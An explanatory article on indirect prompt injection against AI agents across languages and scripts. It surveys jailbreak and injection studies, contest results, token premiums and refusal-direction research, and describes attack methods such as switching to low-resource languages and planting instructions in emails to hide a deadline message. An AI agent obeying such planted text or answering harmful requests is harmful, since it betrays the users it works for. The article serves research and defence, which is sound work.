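# Prompt injection through other languages and scripts in AI agents that read the web and documents

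## How an agent can come to obey text it was only meant to read

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code editor, that carries out a task for a user over several steps. Much of what it reads comes from people other than the user, such as web pages, emails, shared files and product reviews. In an indirect prompt injection attack, someone plants text worded as an instruction in a page or file, and the agent acts on it as if the user had asked.

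Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the concept and name of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a program fetches outside text and passes it to a model, anyone who can write that text can use it to attack the model. They demonstrated this with the chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read the page the user had open. Instructions on that page steered the model even when the user could not see them.

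Agents read web pages and emails in hundreds of languages. Researchers disagree about whether agents obey planted instructions more often when the instructions are in a language or script that the agents' safeguards handle poorly.

### One page, one sequence

A user might open an article about growing tomatoes and ask an agent for a summary. Below the article, a prankster has left a comment asking for every summary of the page to rhyme. The program that runs the agent combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the text of the page, including the comment, into a single input. A tokeniser cuts this input into tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, sometimes less than a character), and replaces each with a number. The model receives the numbers in order and predicts what should come next. If the summary rhymes, the agent has obeyed the prankster.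 A harmful instruction, such as one to forward the user's mail, would reach the model in the same way.

Developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool, and they train the model to give each a different authority. But the tags are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has learned to respect them without any mechanism that enforces it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a note from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with databases, which can receive a query in a form that guarantees the engine will never interpret the user's input as a command. Language models have no such form, and the note concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares the problem to the old telephone network, which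 carried voices and control signals on one line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Moving the commands to a second channel fixed that problem, but nobody has yet built a convincing second channel for language models.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weakly models rely on tags to identify where text comes from. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different tags so that only the tag could account for a difference. Then they put text that sounded like a user inside the tags for tool output. If the tags alone had determined the result, the classifiers would have scored the text as almost 100% tool output. They scored it as 9% to 20% tool output, depending on the model, and mostly as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked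 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Vocabulary does not reliably distinguish commands from other text either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared a collection of system prompts with 50,000 ordinary user messages and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the tokeniser. A list of command words would therefore not work as a defence. Models can still use context to tell instructions from data, with varying success. *ASIDE* (2025) measures this by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of an input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

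### Three texts, possibly in three languages

The tomato example contains three texts by three authors: the user's request, the surrounding page, and the injected instruction. Each can be in a different language. For example, a user might ask in Polish about an English article that contains a comment in Korean.

"Multilingual prompt injection" can therefore describe different situations. If the article and the comment are both in Korean, the comment blends in and only the user's request is in another language. If the article is in English, a Korean comment differs from the text around it, which might make it harder for a safeguard to interpret but easier to notice.

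Greshake and colleagues mentioned language twice in 2023, both times as a problem for the human user. Users cannot easily check a summary of a source in a language they cannot read, and an attacker might persuade someone to paste in a prompt they do not understand. Most later research is about a separate question, whether the model and its safeguards also do worse in some languages.

### Low-resource languages, scripts and token counts

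A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models and filters. Hausa counts as one even though it has tens of millions of speakers. A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Devanagari. Scripts and languages do not match one to one, since hundreds of languages use the Latin alphabet and Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic.

A text's language and script affect how a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The tokeniser has a fixed vocabulary, built from a large sample of text, in which frequent strings get their own token. Most common English words take a single token. Words from a language that was scarce in the sample break into fragments, and one character of a rare script may need several tokens.

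*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares token counts for Serbian text in Cyrillic and Latin script, which changes the script while keeping the language the same. For sentences of about 20 words, it reports that the Cyrillic version takes about 15% more tokens than the Latin one with the tokeniser from Google's Gemma 3 27B. The middle row is based on that figure.

| Same content, about 20 words | Tokens |
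|---|---|
| English | about 26 |
| Serbian in Latin script | about 39 to 42 |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 45 to 48 |

In this case, switching from English to Serbian adds 13 to 16 tokens, and switching from Latin to Cyrillic script adds about six more.

Researchers call the ratio to English the token premium, here 1.7 to 1.8 for Serbian in Cyrillic. *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains that a fair comparison needs translations of the same sentences, since differences in topic and style would otherwise affect the count. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used 997 translated sentence pairs per language and found that Shan, a language of Myanmar with its own script, needed 19 times as many tokens as English under the tokeniser of OpenAI's old GPT-2 and GPT-3. Under a tokeniser that Google had built for many languages, Shan needed fewer than half as many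 tokens as English. The premium therefore depends on both the language and the tokeniser. Among languages with few speakers, those in Latin script mostly had low premiums, while those in other scripts had high ones. Latin script doesn't guarantee a low premium, though. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) found that Piedmontese, a regional language of Italy, still splits into more tokens than its larger neighbours.

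A high tokenisation premium does not reliably show that a model barely knows a language or that its safeguards will fail there. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 tokenisers for 97 languages on comparable amounts of data, and the premiums still varied widely. Vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text beforehand accounted for part of the variation. A token count does show that the same meaning reaches the model as a very different sequence. Only attack tests can show whether caution learned mostly on one kind of sequence carries over to another.

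### Three layers of protection

Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions in untrusted text. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained one model to attack its others so that it could fix their weaknesses before wider release. Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible results of such training. A model might learn to recognise that a passage is page content and ignore its commands, however they are phrased, or it might memorise what typical attacks look like. The first ability should survive translation, but a memorised pattern might not. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely on memorised patterns.

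A filter is a separate classifier that inspects text for injected instructions before or while the agent reads it. Like the agent, it has to be able to process the language the text is written in, and what it catches depends on its training examples. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some products did not apply their input filters to retrieved text at all.

Hard limits are restrictions in ordinary code, which the model cannot override. If the code lets an agent send mail only to addresses in the user's contacts, a message to a stranger will fail whether the instruction behind it was in English, Shan or Morse. This is the only layer that works without understanding language. However, hard limits do not stop injected text from triggering actions the agent is allowed to take. No sensible limit would forbid a rhyming summary, and an email assistant needs to be able to mark messages as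 read.

### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence comes as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the injected instruction asks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts at a public competition:

8,648 ÷ 271,588 ≈ 0.032, or 3.2%

The success rate depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attempt for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, and dividing the same successes by that number gives 12.8%.

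The measured success rate of attacks also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a language model judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, while a set of fixed checks counted 15.4%.

Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3.2% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 28% after ten attempts (1 − 0.968¹⁰) and 96% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure and some targets are harder than others, but the success rate can rise even faster than this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier contest with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On a subset of its attacks, a single try broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model, and ten tries did so for nearly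 all of them on most models.

A 5% rate for one language is therefore informative only when compared with another language's rate from the same test, with the same judge and number of tries.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The 3.2% comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a single marketing email. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program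 confirmed that the agent took the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply gave no hint of it.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked most often on agents that call tools, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. General ability was a poor predictor of a model's attack rate, since the correlation with scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training recipe matters more. When they replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5.

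Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because the attackers could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they ran by default, so the Arena mostly tested safety training. The rates are therefore not forecasts for deployed products.

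The contest is now held repeatedly, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark that allows 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. They did not succeed against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Progress is less even elsewhere. In *INFUSE*, which used a language model to judge the results, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

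The Arena also produced one figure about language. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, with about four strategies per attempt. One of these, "Multilingual Text", covers switching languages or writing in a language other than English. It succeeded 1.9% of the time, the second-lowest rate; the top strategy reached 4.3%. The figure rests on only 1,550 attempts, about 30 of them successful, and participants chose when to use another language and which one, so it is not a controlled comparison with English. The paper describes the strategy as a way to evade filters, but the filters were off, so the figure does not measure how well the strategy evades them.

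## The view that other languages open a real gap

A language model learns most of its languages in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from a large collection of web pages and books. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in English. On the view in this section, a model can therefore understand instructions in languages in which it has had little training to refuse them. For example, an agent may follow instructions in Hindi well but be less likely to refuse a malicious one in Hindi than in English, which an attacker could exploit by switching languages.

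Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that chatbot models gain their multilingual ability in pre-training and that the later safety stage does not properly regulate it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place outside English and, where it does, covers a handful of high-resource languages. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages. The brief lists multilingual prompt injection among the known failure patterns, but gives no success rate and leaves open whether the model or a filter tuned for English is at fault.

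A language gap in refusals does not by itself prove a language gap in resisting injections. To refuse a request for help with a poison, a model has to recognise that the content is harmful, whereas to ignore a planted instruction, it has to recognise that the instruction came from a page, and the content may be as harmless as a request for rhymes. But if Ye and colleagues are right that models mostly memorise typical attacks, and if those attacks were in English, resistance to injections should also be weaker in other languages.

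### The 2023 jailbreak studies

The suspicion began with jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Deng and colleagues translated 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages with Google Translate and sent them to ChatGPT. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pre-training. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the archive each, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. On average, about 11% of answers were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource languages.

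They then collected 315 prompts and hired native speakers to translate them into nine languages, which made translation errors a less likely explanation. The rates were much lower, but the order was the same. ChatGPT answered 0.63% of the English prompts unsafely, 4.34% of those in other high-resource languages, and 14.92% of those in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. For GPT-4 the figures were 0.95%, 3.60% and 10.16%. An attacker who could try all nine languages and needed only one to work succeeded on 27.3% of the prompts against GPT-4.

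Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on safety examples in several languages, and its unsafe rate on translated requests fell by 6.24 points. This is some of the better evidence for the argument, because a gap caused by missing training should shrink when that training is added.

A second 2023 study, by Yong and colleagues, reached a similar result. It found that translating a harmful prompt into a low-resource language worked about as well as more elaborate jailbreaks, according to *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026).

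### Refusals in later models

Plain translation now works less often against commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski selected 47 of Deng's prompts and tested them in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-3-mini. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

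Marx and Dunaiski compare these results with a 2023 rate of 83.49% for Swahili, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. That figure cannot be a rate for plain translation, because ChatGPT's average for the three low-resource languages in the plain translation test was 14.92%. It matches the rates from a different test, in which Deng and colleagues added an English jailbreak text to each request.

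Conversations over several turns still got harmful answers from the newer models, including in English. Depending on the model, 52.7% to 83.6% of the English conversations succeeded, compared with 41.8% to 70.9% of the Swahili ones. Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the machine translations and continue the conversations themselves. Success rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu and by 20 in Afrikaans. They conclude that poor translation had hidden part of the weakness. This is probably partly true, but success also rose by 15 points when a person took over in English, where no translation was needed.

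The gap is much larger in small open models and in languages with very little text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Amharic, Khmer and Yoruba. Between high- and low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% for Google's Gemma 2 and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

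*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, found a similar decline in a commercial model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. With only 14 prompts per language, one answer changes a rate by about seven percentage points, so the order of the four African languages is uncertain, but the gap between them and English is harder to explain by chance.

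The largest recent comparison found no single pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran Deng's prompts in ten languages on 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings, and collected 1.9 million responses. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the argument. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family and all four from DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had simply failed to understand the Bengali, but only about 2% of its responses showed signs of this.

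These results count against the claim that every model is weaker outside English. They are compatible with a narrower claim, that a gap appears when a developer has put a lot of safety work into English and less into other languages. The Grok configurations that answer without a reasoning step were the least safe of those tested, so they had less safety to lose outside English. But this does not explain why they did better in Bengali than in English.

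Zhang, Patel and colleagues also found that answers in low-resource languages varied more from one try to the next, so repeated attempts may matter more in those languages.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model that answers a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. The two cases look the same from the output. Only the second fits the claim that models' ability to understand a language can exceed their caution in it. Aziz and colleagues looked inside their three models to tell the two cases apart.

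For each prompt *x*, they recorded the model's activations at the last token in one of its middle layers, as a list of numbers *h(x)*. They averaged these over harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages to get μ_H and over harmless prompts to get μ_N. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction, and each prompt gets a score for how far its activations point that way:

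v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and to below 15% in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

They then scored prompts in languages they had not used to compute the direction. In most of these languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one at least 85% of the time. The models therefore distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones even in languages where they seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

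As a made-up example, suppose a model refuses when a prompt's score passes 10. In English, harmful prompts score around 14 and harmless ones around 4. In Yoruba, harmful prompts score around 8 and harmless ones around 1. The two kinds are still easy to tell apart in Yoruba, but the model refuses neither. Aziz and colleagues restored many of the missing refusals by artificially raising the score, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase than high-resource ones.

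This is the most specific support for the argument, because it locates the failure between recognising harm and acting on it. But some prompts still got an answer after the push, and the three models are small and date from 2024. Aziz and colleagues also used requests from users. They did not test whether a model's internal representation of where a text came from weakens in the same way, which is what matters for planted instructions.

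### From chatbots to agents

Agents might behave differently from chatbots. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents whose users asked for help with illicit tasks over several turns. Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% for completing these tasks in English and between 46.3% and 48.7% in French, Hindi and Telugu. Qwen3-Next scored 67.9% in English, 73.4% in Hindi and 71.1% in Telugu, and slightly lower in French than in English. The large gaps in refusals seen in chatbots did not carry over to these agents, at least in languages with a moderate amount of text.

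The main evidence that a gap appears in agents under attack comes from *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual benchmark by researchers at Fujitsu and the AI company Cohere. *MAPS* translates four English benchmarks into 11 languages. Three measure ability in general assistant tasks (GAIA), software repair (SWE-Bench) and mathematics (MATH), and the fourth measures security. There are 805 tasks in each language, 400 of them on security, which makes 9,660 across English and the 11 translations.

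Google Translate produced a first version of each text. A language model then checked whether the translation kept the meaning, and either improved or replaced it. If an improved version failed a further check, the first version stayed. Bilingual reviewers read about 2,000 of the results and judged 94% of them usable overall, and 97% of the security tasks. Outright mistranslation is therefore unlikely to account for much of the result.

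The security tasks come from *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024). The benchmark has ten simulated agents for jobs such as system administration and investment, 50 ordinary user tasks, and 400 attack tasks with tools that exist only to carry them out. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools. This makes languages easier to compare, because nobody has to judge a written answer. According to the Frontier Model Forum, language models acting as judges have disagreed substantially with human experts in some languages, with the largest differences in Japanese and Telugu.

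### What MAPS found

Attacks on an agent running OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other 11 languages, a gap of 14.6 points. All 11 had higher success rates than English. With Alibaba's older Qwen2 7B, the rate was 48.2% in English and averaged 57.2% in the other languages. That gap is 9.0 points when computed from the individual languages, though Hofman and colleagues report 8.8.

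The table shows attack success rates in percent. Its two middle columns belong to a translation test with GPT-5-mini.

| Language | GPT-5-mini | Agent decides whether to translate | All input translated first | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | – | – | 48.2 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 44.7 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 57.0 | 39.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| Japanese | 56.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
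| Hindi | 55.0 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| Korean | 53.0 | 54.0 | 44.2 | 57.0 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 45.0 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 39.0 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| German | 40.0 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Russian | 39.5 | 38.0 | 37.2 | 61.5 |
| Italian | 39.2 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 59.2 |
| Spanish | 39.2 | 38.0 | 35.7 | 57.6 |
| Average of the 11 | 47.3 | 43.3 | 40.4 | 57.2 |

With GPT-5-mini, the languages split into two groups that the averages hide. Five are between 53% and 59%, and the other six are between 39% and 43%. The amount of available text does not explain the split. In the grouping that Aziz and colleagues use, six of the 11 languages are high-resource and average 45.4%, while four are medium-resource and average 47.8%. Portuguese is not in their list. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and use the same script, yet they are almost 18 points apart.

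The ranking also changes with the model. Chinese had the highest rate for GPT-5-mini and the lowest for Qwen2, where it was 3.5 points below English. Hofman and colleagues attribute the low rate to Qwen2's strong training in Chinese and Japanese. If they are right, the result supports the general argument, since a model's caution would depend on which languages its developer trained it for. But their evidence is that Qwen2 does well on Chinese and Japanese benchmarks, which mostly shows that it knows the languages, not how much of its safety training was in them.

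GPT-5-mini's accuracy on GAIA's assistant tasks also fell, from 55.3% in English to an average of 46.2% in the other languages. Its accuracy hardly changed on mathematics (82% against 81%) or software repair (32% in both cases). Hofman and colleagues suggest that the size of the drop depends on how much of the input is ordinary language that can be translated, rather than formulas or code. That is plausible, but it rests on four benchmarks that also differ in many other ways.

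Attacks succeeded more often, as the argument predicts, even though a less capable agent might be expected to carry out fewer of them, since it has to understand the injected instruction and pick the right tool. But worse task performance and more successful attacks did not go together language by language. Apart from English, the GPT-5-mini agent did best on GAIA in Japanese, which had the third-highest attack rate.

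The sizes of the gaps are less certain than the decimals suggest. With 400 attempts per language, chance can move a rate near 40% by about five points in either direction. Spanish and Italian, 6.5 points above English, are close to that margin, while Chinese, 26 points above, is far outside it. Hofman and colleagues describe three runs per language, but every GPT-5-mini rate corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 400, as a single run would produce. The tables also show no spread between runs for that model.

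A separate table does give the spread. It seems to hold the Qwen2 results from a first version of the benchmark in 2025, which had ten languages and left out Chinese. Standard deviations across three runs were one point or less. The rate was 53.4% in English and averaged 59.3% in the other languages, a gap of 5.9 points, though Arabic and Japanese were both below English. The other languages averaged higher than English in all three sets of results, but the gap ranges from about 6 to 15 points.

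### What happens if the input is translated first

Hofman and colleagues also tested whether translation into English would close the gap. In one version of the test, the agent decided for itself whether and how to translate its input. In the other, a fixed step translated all of the non-English input before the model saw it. Averaged over the 11 languages, the results for GPT-5-mini were:

- No translation: 47.3%, which is 14.6 points above English
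- Agent decides: 43.3%, which is 10.6 points above English
- Everything translated first: 40.4%, which is 7.7 points above English

Translating everything therefore removed 6.9 of the 14.6 points, or a little under half. (These averages come from the rates for individual languages, and the remaining gap they give differs from the one stated in the paper's text.) On GAIA, with OpenAI's older o1 model, the same step closed about 60% of the accuracy gap.

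Most of the improvement in security came from two languages. When the agent decided for itself whether to translate, the attack success rate fell by 23 percentage points in Chinese and 18 in Portuguese, while the average over the other nine languages barely moved. When everything was translated, Chinese and Portuguese accounted for about two thirds of the total reduction, and the average rate for the other nine fell from 45.0% to 42.1%. In Hebrew, translation raised the rate from 40.5% to 48.0%.

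Hofman and colleagues think the remaining gap comes partly from differences in how well the model's safety training works across languages. This is hard to reconcile with the test, because once all the input is in English, weaker safety training in another language should not matter. A more likely cause is the translation itself. The attack in this condition was translated from English into another language and back, which may have changed its wording enough to affect the result. Judging by the Hebrew figures, such changes can shift the result by several points.

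If so, 40.4% is a fairer baseline than 32.7%, because it also reflects two rounds of translation. The gap due to the model reading another language would then be closer to 7 points than to 15. Paraphrasing the English attacks and measuring how much the success rate changes would test this directly.

### Which text was translated, and how the attack arrived

Hofman and colleagues seem to give conflicting accounts of whether they translated the adversarial prompts. When describing how they built the dataset, they write that the prompts were "preserved exactly", like equations and code. But in their discussion, they write that direct translations of English attacks were enough to make agents break the rules.

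The second description fits the details better. *MAPS* translated 400 security tasks, and the original benchmark has 400 attack tasks but only 50 user tasks. The instructions to reviewers describe the security samples as tasks that probe unsafe or manipulative instructions to agents. The original benchmark was also one of the two with the highest share of translated text. The translated text was therefore very probably the attacker's. The phrase "preserved exactly" may refer to the stock wording that the original benchmark puts around each attack task. If so, part of every attack would have stayed in English.

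Hofman and colleagues also left the system prompts and tools in English, so a Korean attack reached an agent that was otherwise working in English. This differs from a Korean user asking about a Korean page. The security part of their work mostly tests foreign-language attacks in an English system, although the results are often read as a warning for people who use agents in other languages.

It is also unclear how much of the result concerns indirect prompt injection. The 2025 version used both indirect attacks and direct ones, in which the attacker's text is added to the user's request, and the published rates do not separate them. In the original English benchmark, Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that direct attacks on Qwen2 7B succeeded 55.2% of the time and indirect ones 9.0%. An even mixture would give about 32%, but the English rate for Qwen2 in *MAPS* is 48.2%. Unless the setup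 changed in other ways, direct attacks probably account for most of the successes. A web page can deliver only indirect attacks, for which the gap between languages could be larger or smaller than the combined figure.

The choice of languages, on the other hand, probably makes *MAPS* understate the gap. None of its 11 languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure, and Hofman and colleagues name Amharic and Uyghur as examples of languages a later version could add. In the refusal tests by Aziz and colleagues, medium-resource languages scored 9 points lower than high-resource ones, and low-resource languages scored 44 points lower. If resistance to injected instructions falls in the same way, *MAPS* leaves out the languages where the drop is largest. But an agent also has to understand an attack to carry it out, and Marx and Dunaiski got fewer harmful answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu,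 along with more irrelevant or garbled ones.

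## The view that another language adds little or weakens the attack

An injected instruction works only if the agent interprets it correctly, picks the right tool and fills in the right details. A model that handles a language poorly can fail at any of these steps. On this view, such failures offset whatever the attacker gains from sparse safety training in that language, so translating a working English attack adds little and may even make it fail.

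Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe attacks that Google DeepMind ran against its own models. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking a model's inability to follow instructions for security.

This view is compatible with the idea that safety training is weaker outside English, because an attack's success depends on both ability and resistance:

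attack success = P(agent can carry out the instruction) × P(agent does not resist, given that it can)

The numbers below are invented.

| Language | Can carry it out | Does not resist | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| One the model knows fairly well | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| One the model barely knows | 30% | 30% | 9% |

Resistance weakens from row to row, but the attack works best in the middle rows. If real models behave like this, poor comprehension protects an agent only in languages it can barely process, and that protection shrinks as the model improves in them.

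### Following instructions in other languages

Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicIFEval*, measured how well 22 models follow simple instructions in English and 14 Indic languages. They used the same 321 prompts in every language, with instructions that a program can check, such as writing a fixed number of sentences or including a certain word. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which a model followed every instruction.

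| Model | English | Average of 14 Indic languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.9 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 |

Poor comprehension could protect an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, which missed most of the Indic prompts, but it could do little to protect one built on Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5-mini scored 88.8% in Hindi, only three points below its English score, and attacks on it in *MAPS* succeeded far more often in Hindi than in English.

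Models had more trouble when a prompt in an Indic language asked for an answer in English. The gap between Hindi and English was 28 points on these prompts and 11 to 16 points on other kinds of instruction. A Hindi attack on an agent that otherwise works in English requires a similar switch between languages, so it may fail more often than the model's general command of Hindi would suggest.

Some of the apparent weakness comes from translation. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which covers 30 languages, reports an accuracy gap of 25% to 35% between high- and low-resource languages, and finds that machine-translated prompts understate a model's accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with prompts adapted to the language by people. A test that machine-translates English attacks may therefore make them look weaker than attacks written by a fluent speaker.

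The effect of a language also depends on the model and the instruction. In *Imperative Interference* (2026), Claude Haiku followed one instruction every time in English and never in Mandarin, while Gemini did the opposite. Translation can make an instruction stronger by accident. Haiku followed another instruction half the time in English but every time in Mandarin, where the translator had put a key word in bold.

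Switching from English to another language lowers agents' performance more on long tasks than on simple instructions. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks in a simulated phone environment, with apps such as email and a calendar, into ten languages. They gave seven agents three attempts at each task. The share of tasks solved at least once was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English, depending on the agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% in English to 73.6% in the other languages. An analysis of Claude's failures attributed 55% of this drop to the agent's own mistakes, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the grading.

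Caciolai and colleagues examined three of the agents more closely and found that, outside English, they used more of their tool calls for reading and 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points fewer for actions that change something. Many injected instructions ask for such actions, so the shift works slightly against the attacker. But some agents did more than they were asked. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, the most consequential errors of this kind arose because the text lacked the articles and plural markings that show how many items a request covers.

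Larger models did not close the gap on these tasks, which was 8.1 points for the smallest of four Qwen models and 12.7 for the largest. Repeated attempts narrowed Claude's gap from 14.0 points with one attempt to 9.1 with three, but retrying did not make up the loss for most of the other agents. But an injected instruction often asks for a single action, such as marking an email as read. That is closer to the simple instructions in *IndicIFEval*, on which the best models score almost as well as in English.

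Mixing languages can itself make an agent less successful at its tasks. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average task success fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when the descriptions of an agent's tools were in five languages instead of only English.

### Failing to understand and refusing

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested the comprehension argument more directly, although the harmful requests came from users. Each request included a web address, and the model decided whether to fetch the page before writing an answer. The test covered 296 harmful requests, ten models and seven languages.

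In a separate check, the models had to write an English summary of each request's goal. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. After fetching a page, these models gave harmful answers to 64.3% of the English requests and 52.7% of those in the other four languages.

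Poor comprehension seems to account for the drop. With copyright requests excluded, the share of harmful answers was about the same in English (67.9%) and the other languages (71.0%) when the models understood the request. When they did not, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. Harmful answers fell mainly because unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals stayed near 25% of all answers.

By contrast, four commercial models understood most requests in every language, and their share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages. This resembles the invented example above, in which the attack works best in languages that the model knows fairly well.

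Models still used tools in languages they understood poorly. Across all ten models, the share of harmful requests that led to a fetch rose from 46.9% in English to 67.4% in the other languages. Among the small open models, it reached 92.1% in the four languages they understood least. This weakens the comprehension argument, because in an injection attack the tool call may itself be the harm. An agent that understands little of an instruction might still make the call if the instruction contains all the details the call needs.

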